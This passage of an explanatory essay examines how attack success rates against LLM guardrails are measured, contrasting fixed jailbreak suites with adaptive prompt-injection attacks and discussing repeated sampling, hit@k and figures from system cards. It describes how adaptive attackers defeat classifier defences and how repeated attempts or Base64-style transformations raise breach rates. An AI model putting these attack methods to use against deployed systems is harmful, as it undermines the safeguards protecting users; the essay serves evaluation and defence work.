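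Old failures can also seem to disappear without any fix. If 100 variants each succeed 20% of the time, about 20 will cause a breach on the first run. If the team saves those 20 and reruns them once, only about four will succeed again. The other 16 will look fixed, but the team saved them only because each happened to succeed on the first run. Running the old and new versions of the guardrail on the saved cases the same number of times would expose the mistake.

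Promptfoo's tool can automatically mix past failures with new tests. In the *Retry Strategy* example, it generates five new tests, adds past failures against the same target, removes duplicates and keeps the five "most relevant". The share of past failures in those five may vary from run to run, and the success rate would vary with it. Reporting the two groups separately solves this problem. Retesting past failures shows whether earlier fixes still hold, and the new tests give a better idea of how the system handles requests that it hasn't already failed.

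### What toolmakers say about a clean run

The people who make these tools are often more cautious than those who quote the scores. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* says that a `PASS` "is evidence, not a guarantee", because a language model judges the results, the cases and strategies are finite, and model outputs are random. It also warns that a pass in one risk category is not evidence about the others. garak's FAQ answers "No" to the question of whether the tool's results have scientific validity. Gupta writes that Jailbreaker is not meant to decide whether a model is "secure".

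The case for fixed suites, as their makers present it, holds despite these warnings. If a new version blocks 30 variants that reliably caused breaches in the old one, the team has good evidence of an improvement against those variants. If the new version fails variants that the old one reliably stopped, the team has a reason to delay the release. Both claims concern a known list of attacks. A claim of robustness also covers attacks that a fixed suite doesn't test, including those of an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal.

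The list also has to change over time, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, which explains how to reduce a whole run to one number, notes that no garak score is stable over time. The same system will most likely score worse on a newer version of the tool, and scores are comparable only when the version and configuration are the same. A team that wants both reliable comparisons and current attacks therefore needs to keep running the old suite for a while after adopting the new one.

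## The case for adaptive testing

Adaptive tests use the target's responses to choose the next variant. Researchers who favour them accept that a fixed suite can find real weaknesses, but object to treating a low jailbreak success rate on such a suite as a sign of robustness.

### The strongest possible attacker

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that a defence should be judged by how well it withstands the strongest possible attacker, one who knows how it works, adapts to it and has a lot of computing power. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, takes this standard from computer security. Cryptographers, for example, assume the enemy knows a cipher's design, because designs leak and a cipher that relied on a secret design would then be useless.

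A fixed list of attacks doesn't measure how well a defence withstands an attacker who adapts to it. The list contains prompts that worked against some earlier model, and developers may have used the same or similar prompts to build the defence. A good score may therefore only mean that the defence recognises old attacks. In most uses of machine learning, that would still have some value because new cases tend to resemble old ones, but an attacker deliberately looks for cases that differ.

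Nasr and colleagues apply the same logic to adaptive tests, including their own. A test may fail to break a defence only because the tester didn't find the right attack. They conclude that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", so testers should try as hard as they can to break it. In their own tests, they bypassed 12 recent defences, most with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported rates near zero.

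### The parallel with image classifiers

The argument draws on a decade of research into adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered to make a classifier mislabel them. Researchers regularly broke defences published at leading conferences, using variants of simple, known attacks. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images didn't protect it against new alterations. Training that searched for new alterations as it went along did help, but only against the kinds of alteration it searched for. Nasr and colleagues think that people who test language model defences have forgotten these lessons, and that adaptive testing is in a worse state than it was for image classifiers ten years ago.

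They also say that the parallel with image models is limited. Automated search needed little compute to break image defences and did so more reliably than any person could. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people routinely do better. Testers therefore have no standard attack strong enough to rely on, which helps explain why so many use fixed lists.

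*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolbox for robustness research, points out another difference between attacks on image models and attacks on chatbots. Image researchers usually limit how far an attacker may alter a picture, so every attack works under the same constraint. A chatbot's user can type almost anything, so no such limit makes sense, and researchers often compare attacks that used different amounts of time and computation.

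### Fixed and adaptive tests of the same defences

Nasr and colleagues mostly compare their results with figures from each defence's original paper. He, Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of test themselves for *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). They studied prompt injection attacks on agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

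The seven defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting and Sandwiching add markers or reminders around the untrusted text in the model's prompt.
- Prompt Guard and PIGuard are classifiers that screen the text an agent retrieves.
- DataSentinel and MELON look for signs that the retrieved text has changed the model's behaviour.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model itself to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text.

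Only the two classifiers and the two behaviour checks are guardrails in the sense used here.

For the fixed test, the researchers applied five families of ready-made injections to 420 cases. For the adaptive test, they used six attacks that revised the injection after seeing how the agent behaved, and ran them on 40 cases. These are the success rates with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, so lower is better:

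| Defence | Highest, fixed | Highest, adaptive | Average, fixed | Average, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 3.9% | 20.8% |
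| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 12.5% |

Each "highest" figure is the result of the most successful attack on that defence. The average of these figures across the seven defences rose from 21.7% in the fixed test to 41.8% in the adaptive test. With Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the study, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points.

Part of this rise comes from the choice of cases. He and colleagues picked 40 in which the undefended model was already vulnerable, so the adaptive rates would probably have been higher even if adapting had achieved nothing. A rough calculation for PIGuard gives an idea of the size of this effect. The fixed attack that did best against PIGuard succeeded in 24 of the 420 cases, and the same attack succeeded in 108 cases when the model had no defence. If PIGuard's 24 failures were all among those 108, and the 40 chosen cases were typical of the 108, PIGuard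 would have failed in about

40 × 24/108 ≈ 9

of the 40 cases, or 22%, against the fixed attack. Against the strongest adaptive attack it failed in 20. On these assumptions, the choice of cases accounts for more than a third of PIGuard's rise from 5.7% to 50%, and adaptation for the rest. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would give a firmer answer.

Comparing each defence with the undefended model on the same 40 cases avoids the problem. In the adaptive test, PIGuard's average rate was 33.8% and the undefended model's was 32.1%, so PIGuard gave no measurable protection, although it had cut the average from 33.3% to 3.3% in the fixed test. MetaSecAlign kept some of its protective effect, with an average rate of 12.5% in the adaptive test.

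The ranking of the defences changed too. On both models, PIGuard had the lowest average rate of the seven defences in the fixed test and the highest in the adaptive test. A team that chose its defence from the fixed results would have picked the one that did worst against adaptive attacks.

He and colleagues wrote the paper to introduce their own defence, RETA, so they had an interest in showing that existing defences fall short. RETA's average adaptive rates were 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models. The researchers chose the attacks behind those figures, so by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, an outside team should now try to break RETA.

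### Defences that held

Adaptive attacks don't always succeed more often than fixed ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% of the time with it. An attack designed to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers used one weak model and one attack template, and they say that stronger attacks remain untested.

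Such a system is plausibly harder for attackers to adapt to. A classifier has to recognise malicious text, which an attacker can reword. A rule about tool calls applies to the action, so it blocks a forbidden payment whatever wording led to it.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a larger test, in which an attacking agent sent more than 20,000 attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each response before delivery let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was trying to extract secrets planted in the system, which presumably suited this filter because a program can search for a known secret. A similar check for harmful advice would be harder to write. Still, both studies suggest that adaptive tests can separate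 stronger defences from weaker ones.

### Rankings in GuardVal

*GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also reports that adaptive tests change rankings, in this case of models. The researchers had eight language models attack one another and themselves. The attacking model kept revising its prompt until it succeeded, and the researchers counted the rounds. In the misinformation results, 56 of the 64 pairings took more than one round on average, so a test that stopped after the first round would have recorded mostly passes. The slowest pairing took 13 rounds.

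TrustLLM, a fixed benchmark, also ranked five of the models. In GuardVal's ranking, GPT-4 and Llama2-7b swapped first and second place, Mistral-7b and Vicuna-7b swapped fourth and fifth, and GPT-3.5 stayed third. Zhang and colleagues see these differences as evidence of the limits of fixed benchmarks.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because GuardVal's score combines defence and attack. The score is the number of rounds other models need to break a model minus the number it needs to break them, so a model can move up by being a better attacker. Ranking the five models only by the paper's defence figures gives the same order as TrustLLM. The swaps therefore come entirely from the attack figures and don't show that the fixed benchmark misjudged how well these models resist attacks. PIGuard's fall from first to last is much better evidence that a fixed test can mislead someone choosing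 a defence.

### Attackers with limited resources

Few deployments face an attacker with unlimited resources. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares attacks at equal query budgets, on the grounds that real attackers pay for their queries and risk detection if they keep sending suspicious ones. A shop's chatbot may mostly face bored customers who give up after a few tries.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether defences work, not how hard each one is to break. They accept that some security mechanisms are safe because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can provide. But they don't think a defence belongs in that class if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of GPUs, the chips used for AI, for 24 hours. Strong attackers can also matter where most attackers are weak, because they can publish working prompts for others to copy.

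The two sides disagree less about detectors than a reader would expect from the headline figures. Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence, and grant that they are fairly easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. If those are the attacks a company worries about, a fixed suite of well-known jailbreaks is a reasonable test of its detector.

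An attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter more than the number of queries available. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compared attackers who took the defence into account when choosing an attack with attackers who ignored it. Each had 4, 8 or 16 queries to make the choice. On Gemma 3, an open model from Google, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 16 raised the paper's risk score only from 0.53 to 0.57 for attackers who ignored the defence. For attackers who took it into account, the score was already 0.85 with 4 queries. On Qwen 3.8, however, the score stayed below 0.05 in every condition, and attackers who ignored the defence did slightly better with 4 and 8 queries. Test results should therefore state whether attackers took the defence into account as well as how many queries they had, though the importance of this information seems to vary by model.

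### Cost and repeatability

Adaptive tests cost much more than fixed ones, which is why He and colleagues used only 40 cases. One of their attacks could run the agent up to 200 times per case. On the full set, that would have meant up to

420 × 200 = 84,000

runs for one attack on one defence, compared with 420 for a fixed template. A small company could afford the 420 after every update, but probably not the 84,000.

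The results are also harder to repeat. Nasr et al. reached a 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign in AgentDojo. He et al. used the same benchmark and the same general type of attack, but reached 25% with one model and 20% with the other. The test cases were different, and the underlying models probably were too. Someone who read only one of the papers would get a very different idea of MetaSecAlign from someone who read only the other.

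Even the order of the tests can affect the result. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) used the outcomes of earlier requests to decide which of 30 stored attacks to try on later ones. The target was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with and without defences such as Meta's LlamaGuard classifier. With LlamaGuard in place, reordering the requests changed one method's success rate by up to seven percentage points. The variation fell to one point when a language model also advised on which attacks suited each request.

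Testers can run an adaptive test several times and report the range of results. If they also add the successful prompts to their regression suite, they need to repeat the expensive search only occasionally, such as before a major release.

### What automated search misses

A low success rate for an automated attacker may reflect a weak attacker rather than a strong defence. In a red-teaming competition run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded every time on a selected set of defences and scenarios, while the researchers' automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the participants because it sets their combined efforts against one program, but real systems also face many attackers. A company that relied on the program alone would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses in that set.

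He and colleagues chose 40 cases in which at least one simple fixed attack had already worked against an undefended Qwen model. The best of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against the same model in only 23 of them, even though an off-the-shelf template had worked in all 40. An adaptive test can therefore miss weaknesses that a fixed suite would catch, so it makes sense to run both.

An attacker model that is rewarded only for success can also get stuck on a few tactics, because it tends to repeat whatever worked before. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that attacks became less varied as training went on, although changes in their length explain part of the decline. By the 24th round of training, at least one of every eight attacks succeeded for every harmful request in the development set. The study is exploratory and used one attacker model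 and one defender model. In a pilot experiment by He and colleagues, the attacks generated for training also concentrated on two templates. A high success rate may therefore come from a few weaknesses, and a team that fixes them could get a clean result on the next run while other weaknesses remain.

For these reasons, Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies keep using human testers and tell them about any defences in the system.

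### Results at a stated budget

For a single deployment, much of this dispute depends on what the attackers know and how large their budget is, both of which the company can write down before testing. Without that information, published results are hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, finds no basis for a universal ranking of defences because researchers have tested them under different assumptions about access and budget. It describes current methods as able to offer "bounded rather than absolute robustness".

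*AttriGuard* (2026), a paper about a defence for agents, clearly states its assumptions about the attacker. The attacker has a written description of the defence and can see signs of what it is doing, such as which tool calls it blocked. The attacker can't see the model's internal states and gets 200 evaluations per test case. Readers can compare these assumptions with their own systems. For example, if a company hides its guardrail's decisions from users, an attacker gets less feedback than the paper assumes.

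The budget also needs a unit. *AdversariaLLM* counts queries, elapsed time and computing operations, and it measures the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of sampling harmful outputs with it. This separation matters for defences that limit how often a user can try. Such a limit would slow down an attacker who has to send hundreds of messages to the live system, but it would do little against one who develops the prompt on an open model and sends it once.

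The tester can then plot the success rate against the budget instead of reporting a single number. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* gives enough figures to draw a short curve for GPT-5.2. The "fixed order" rows use an order based on how well each attack worked in earlier tests. The "adaptive order" rows also use a language model's advice and feedback from earlier requests. All the rows draw on the same 30 attacks:

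| Setup | Within 1 attempt | Within 3 | Within 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail, fixed order | 36.0% | 69.0% | 77.0% |
| No guardrail, adaptive order | 44.0% | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| LlamaGuard, fixed order | 3.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| LlamaGuard, adaptive order | 14.0% | 33.2% | 34.6% |

Even when the order was adaptive, LlamaGuard more than halved the success rate at five attempts, so it was worth having against an attacker limited to that many. But the fixed order made it look considerably better than it was. With a fixed order, the success rate stopped rising at 19% after three attempts, although attackers still had effective options. Choosing adaptively from the same list brought the rate to nearly 35%. Feedback was only part of the reason, since the language model's advice alone raised the rate at five attempts to 28%.

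Success rates can keep rising well beyond five attempts. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for adaptive prompt injection attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Suppose the company with the customer-service assistant locks an account after ten suspicious requests. If new accounts are hard to get, the attack success rate at about ten attempts is the one that matters, and the company can decide in advance how high a rate it would accept. If anyone can open a new account in a minute, the company needs results for hundreds of attempts, or a better way of limiting accounts.

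## The case for defining the rate before comparing it

Two published success rates can both be correct and still give no reason to think one system is safer than the other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that this often happens in red-team research because papers compare rates that measure different things or measure them badly.

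### What a success rate estimates

The argument starts with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. Doctors want to know what would happen to other patients, so they use these figures as estimates for a wider population. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and three years in the other, adding more patients would not make the comparison fair.

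An ASR is also an estimate. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a threat model defines the quantity behind it, and has three parts:

- The success criterion defines which responses count as unwanted behaviour.
- The goal distribution describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as the number of attempts.

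If the attacker gets one response per request, the quantity is

α = P(the response meets the success criterion), for a request drawn from the goal distribution

For the customer-service assistant, α might be the chance that a stranger who asks for a customer's phone number gets it in one message. A tester can't observe α directly, so the 40 probes stand in for everything strangers might ask, and the judge stands in for the success criterion.

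Comparing two ASRs is sound if the quantities they are meant to measure are comparable and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Confidence intervals can't establish either one, because they only show how much a rate might vary by chance. A large test will have a narrow interval even if it measures the wrong quantity.

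### One response against 392

The main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own attack, Generation Exploitation, with GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Generation Exploitation had an ASR of 0.89 and GCG had 0.31, and Huang's team concluded that their method was more effective.

GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt and revises that string over 500 steps. The researchers then collected a single response to the prompt with the final string. Generation Exploitation leaves the prompt alone and changes the settings that control how the model picks its words. The researchers collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the judge assessed it. In effect, the attack succeeded if any of the 392 responses was a breach.

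With that many attempts, even a prompt that works once in a hundred tries nearly always counts as a success:

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

The same prompt would count as a success 1% of the time under the rule for GCG. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 don't show that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search worked.

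They also repeated the experiment on the same 100 prompts, with 49 responses per prompt at every setting. At almost every setting, about 20% of the 13B model's individual responses succeeded. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success.

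Suppose 20 of 100 prompts always work and the other 80 never do. The share of prompts that succeed at least once is 20%, whether each gets one response or 49. If every prompt instead works a fifth of the time, that share is 20% with one response but almost 100% with 49. Huang's team had reported that some settings make models more vulnerable. For this model, most of the increase came from combining random settings with many attempts. On the smaller 7B model, the success rate for single responses rose more clearly with temperature.

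### Repeating the plain request

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks beat unaltered prompts when both get the same number of attempts. They used 160 prompts from a 2024 study by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. That study counted a jailbreak as successful on a prompt if any of about 50 attempts worked, but it tried the unaltered prompt only once.

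When Chouldechova's team tried each unaltered prompt 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, the ASR was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88 on that model, with a margin of error of 0.04, and most of the others were below 0.6. A user who kept repeating an unaltered prompt would therefore have done about as well as with the best jailbreak and better than with most.

The comparison is only approximate. The two studies used different judges, which Chouldechova's team expected to mostly agree but did not compare. The team also used a very high temperature, 2.0, and customers of a finished chatbot usually can't change that setting. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 0.83 doesn't show how a current model would behave. The arithmetic still applies to any model whose responses vary.

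### "Harmful" prompts that break no policy

Another problem with the 160 prompts is that the models often complied without a jailbreak. Chu's team wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of large AI providers, and counted every compliant response as a failure. With no jailbreak and only one attempt, the ASR ranged from 0.31 on Llama 2 7B to 0.52 on Vicuna 7B, and in some categories it reached 0.8 to 0.94.

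Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts to find out why. One "adult content" prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. For the "political activities" category, they compared each of the ten prompts with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two.

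Many of these prompts were "can you…" questions, which Promptfoo warns about. Others produced answers too vague to matter. Given a prompt for persuasive scripts for calling voters, Llama 3 wrote a bland greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and office. The policy listed campaign materials aimed at specific groups as an example of banned content, but this script wasn't aimed at any particular group.

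Llama 3 refused the only prompt that clearly asked for a violation. A model that refused that prompt and answered the other nine could have an ASR of 90% in this category without one clear violation. Chu's team reported a rate above 0.80 for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. The borderline cases are debatable, but a rate based on these prompts can't support that conclusion. The 0.83 rate from repeated sampling was measured on the same 160 prompts, so it must also include some harmless answers.

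### Tests, probes and transformations

The same results can produce several different ASRs, even when everyone agrees which responses were breaches. Take the run of 280 tests described earlier, with 40 probes in seven forms each, and suppose that 12 tests end in a breach. Three patterns are possible, among many others:

- **One weak form.** Twelve different probes succeed, all in Base64.
- **Scattered.** Twelve different probes succeed, two in each of the six transformed versions.
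- **Two weak topics.** Two probes succeed in all six transformed versions, and no other probe succeeds.

| Rate | One weak form | Scattered | Two weak topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches per test | 4.3% (12/280) | 4.3% (12/280) | 4.3% (12/280) |
| Probes with at least one breach | 30% (12/40) | 30% (12/40) | 5% (2/40) |
| Most successful transformation | 30% (12/40) | 5% (2/40) | 5% (2/40) |

An engineer would respond differently to each pattern. If the breaches are concentrated in one form, the guardrail may need to decode Base64. If they are concentrated in two topics, the guardrail probably fails to recognise those requests once their wording changes at all. If they are scattered, they might be due to chance, and repeating the tests would help to find out. Someone who received only the 4.3% couldn't tell which pattern had occurred.

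Researchers use all three kinds of rate, sometimes under the same name. Chu's team used "Top-1" for the share of prompts on which at least one attempt worked. The GPTFuzzer paper, which introduced an attack that mutates jailbreak templates, used it for the success rate of the best template across all prompts. With scattered breaches, the first definition gives 30% and the second gives 5%.

Picking the best transformation after seeing the results also inflates its measured rate. If six transformations each have a true success rate of 5%, and each is tested independently on 40 probes, the highest observed rate will average nearly 10%. Testing the chosen transformation again on new probes removes this bias. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore separate rates measured on the prompts used to choose or tune an attack from rates measured on fresh prompts.

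They found that papers often define the ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. Readers usually can't resolve the ambiguity later. Anyone can calculate all the rates in the table if the tester saves every attempt with its probe, transformation and verdict, but not from the 4.3% alone.

### From one attempt to many

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

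1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice the tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a few responses. garak avoids putting this rough estimate into the formula. Its hit@k score uses a method that Chen and colleagues developed in 2021 for models that write code. For a prompt with n responses, of which c are breaches,

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k responses that contain no breach. For one breach in five responses:

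- hit@1 = 1 − 4/5 = 20%
- hit@3 = 1 − 4/10 = 60%
- hit@5 = 1 − 0/1 = 100%

The simpler formula with p = 0.2 gives 49% for three attempts and 67% for five. Hit@k is meant to be right on average across prompts, so the score for one prompt can seem too high, as when a prompt that worked once in five tries gets 100%. Suppose many prompts each have a true success rate of 20%. After five responses each, about a third will show no breach and get a hit@5 of 0%. The rest will get 100%, so the average is the correct 67%. For a single prompt, hit@5 after five responses only shows whether there was a breach.

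garak always reports hit@k for the full number of responses that each prompt received. It leaves a prompt out of the score for a given k if too few of its responses could get a verdict. hit@1 and hit@5 in the same report may therefore cover different prompts, and garak lists the number of prompts beside each score so that readers can check. They also need to watch the direction of the numbers, since a higher hit@k is worse and the pass rate elsewhere in the same report is better when higher.

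### Attempt counts in 2026 system cards

Some AI companies now publish attack success rates for more than one attempt in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives results for prompt injection on a benchmark run with the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

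The card also reports tests with an adaptive attacker that made 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. With extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards, the attacker's success rate per attempt was almost the same against Opus 5 as a coding agent (0.56%) and as an agent that controls a computer's screen (0.54%). But the attacker succeeded in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. That works out at about 45 successes across the 13 coding scenarios and about 15 in the one computer-use scenario.

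These figures show what goes wrong when someone applies the formula for k attempts to an average rate. The table adds the Claude Opus 4.5 results mentioned earlier, which also appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in March 2026:

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts (k) | Formula | Reported |
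|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every row because it assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. Some are broken easily, while others resist hundreds of attempts. The easy ones raise the average success rate, but each can only count once. A pessimistic estimate can be useful to a cautious company, but it misleads anyone who uses it to compare two systems, because the size of the error depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios.

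*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by estimating the whole spread of success rates across prompts. The method assumes that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. It finds the a and b that best explain how many attempts succeeded on each prompt, and the predicted ASR after N attempts is then

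1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. The paper reports that a small number of attempts per prompt is enough for a reliable fit, and the prompts needn't all have the same number.

The prediction still depends on the shape of the curve near zero, where a few attempts give little information. A Beta distribution that matches the Opus 4.5 results for one and ten attempts predicts about 85% for a hundred, well above the reported 63%. The method was designed for repeated sampling of the same prompts and is fitted to results for each prompt, so this isn't a fair test of it. But the gap suggests some caution about predicting the result of a hundred attempts from ten.

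### When the benchmark changes

Reporting the number of attempts isn't enough to make success rates from two system cards comparable. In July, Anthropic reported a success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 at 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts on a benchmark with the same name.

In the meantime, the test had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, including some from newer competitions. The September test also had Anthropic's general blocking classifiers switched on, which sometimes passed requests to an older model. The card doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so the increase is not evidence that Opus 5 became easier to attack.

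In the September test, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% and Opus 5 scored 4.8%, almost five times as high. Someone who took the Opus 5 figure from the July card would think that the rate had only halved.

Qwen 3.8's overall rate in the September comparison covers a different set of goals from the other models' rates because Qwen didn't take the computer-use tests. Those tests were the hardest for Fable 5.1, with an attack success rate of 4.1% for 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Gray Swan also tested Claude models without their specific protections against prompt injection, while other companies' models may have had extra safeguards.

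Even within one table, the choice of rate can change the conclusion. The July card includes results with and without a guardrail that inspects what tools return to the model. (Anthropic calls this guardrail "probes", a name unrelated to test prompts.) With it on, Claude Mythos 5's share of successful attempts in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The guardrail seems to have helped slightly by the first measure and done harm by the second. But successes fell only from about 36 to 33 in 8,000 attempts, so chance could easily explain both changes.

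Comparing companies is even harder because few publish this much. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers in June 2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had no prompt injection benchmark, and Meta's used AgentDojo. A buyer could not have used these documents to rank the four companies' models.

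### Scores from different probes

Scores from different probes within a single garak report also lack a common scale, so garak's developers warn against comparing them. In NVIDIA's 2023 scan, the unprotected bot did far worse on the knownbadsignatures probes than on the continuation probes, but the knownbadsignatures prompts may be harder to resist, or their detector may be stricter. A failure on one set of probes may also do far more damage than a failure on another.

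Chouldechova and colleagues make the same objection to comparing ASRs across categories of harm. A test might contain beginner-level prompts on adult content and graduate-level prompts on hate speech, and the results would then reflect the difficulty of the prompts. They accept such a comparison if both sets of prompts come from what users ask a deployed system. In that case, a higher rate for one category means the system fails more often on such requests in everyday use, which may be what its owner wants to know.

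garak offers a partial solution by comparing each score with those of other models on the same probe. garak's *Calibration* describes a reference set, or "bag", of recent models in a range of sizes, with no more than two from any provider. For each pairing of probe and detector, the developers calculate the mean pass rate and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the models differ. The tested system then gets a Z-score:

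Z = (its pass rate − mean pass rate) / standard deviation

Suppose the reference models pass a probe 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A system that passes 45% of the time gets a Z-score of +1.5, which garak labels "much better than average", although the system fails 55% of the tests. On an easier probe, where the reference models average 96% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a system that passes 93% of the time gets a Z-score of -1.5 and ranks as much worse than average, although it fails only 7% of the tests.

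The Z-score helps show whether a low score reflects a hard probe or a weak system, but not how much harm a failure would do. It also depends on which models are in the comparison group, and the developers prefer open models because they are easier to test. A company that scans an application with several guardrails may get high Z-scores mainly because the application is being compared with models that have no guardrails.

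garak also uses Z-scores when it reduces a run to one number, which lies between 1 and 5. For each pairing of probe and detector, garak converts the pass rate and the Z-score into grades and keeps the lower one. It then takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of two tiers of probes, and gives the more important tier twice the weight. The harmonic mean makes poor results more visible. Grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5. Even so, the developers warn that relying on this number instead of the full report is a security risk "without exceptions".

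### Comparisons that survive, and single breaches

Applied strictly, these conditions would rule out most comparisons between published papers, but fewer comparisons within a company. A team that sends the same saved prompts to two versions of its guardrail, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, is at least measuring the same quantity both times. The judge could still make more errors on one version's responses than on the other's.

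A mismatch also matters less when we know which side it favours. In the July card, one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). The difference in attempts favours GPT-5.6 Sol, as would any extra safeguards on OpenAI's side, so Opus 5 was clearly harder to break on that set of attacks. In the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31, the method with the higher rate also had more attempts, which may explain part of the gap.

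*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) criticises Chouldechova and colleagues for giving only a qualitative diagnosis, without calculating how much evidence is missing or identifying where more data would fill the gap. This is a fair criticism of the general argument, although Chouldechova and colleagues do measure the effect of repeated attempts in their own experiments. More data would not fix a mismatch like 392 responses against one, because both rates would become more precise but remain just as hard to compare.

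One confirmed breach still proves a weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where testers look for examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common it is.

The success criterion still matters for a single result, since advice about dating apps is not a breach even if the judge flags it. The number of attempts also matters when the company decides what to fix first. A prompt that reveals a phone number half the time needs attention before one that works once in 392 attempts, unless attackers can easily make thousands of attempts.

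## Does blocking known variants predict blocking new ones?

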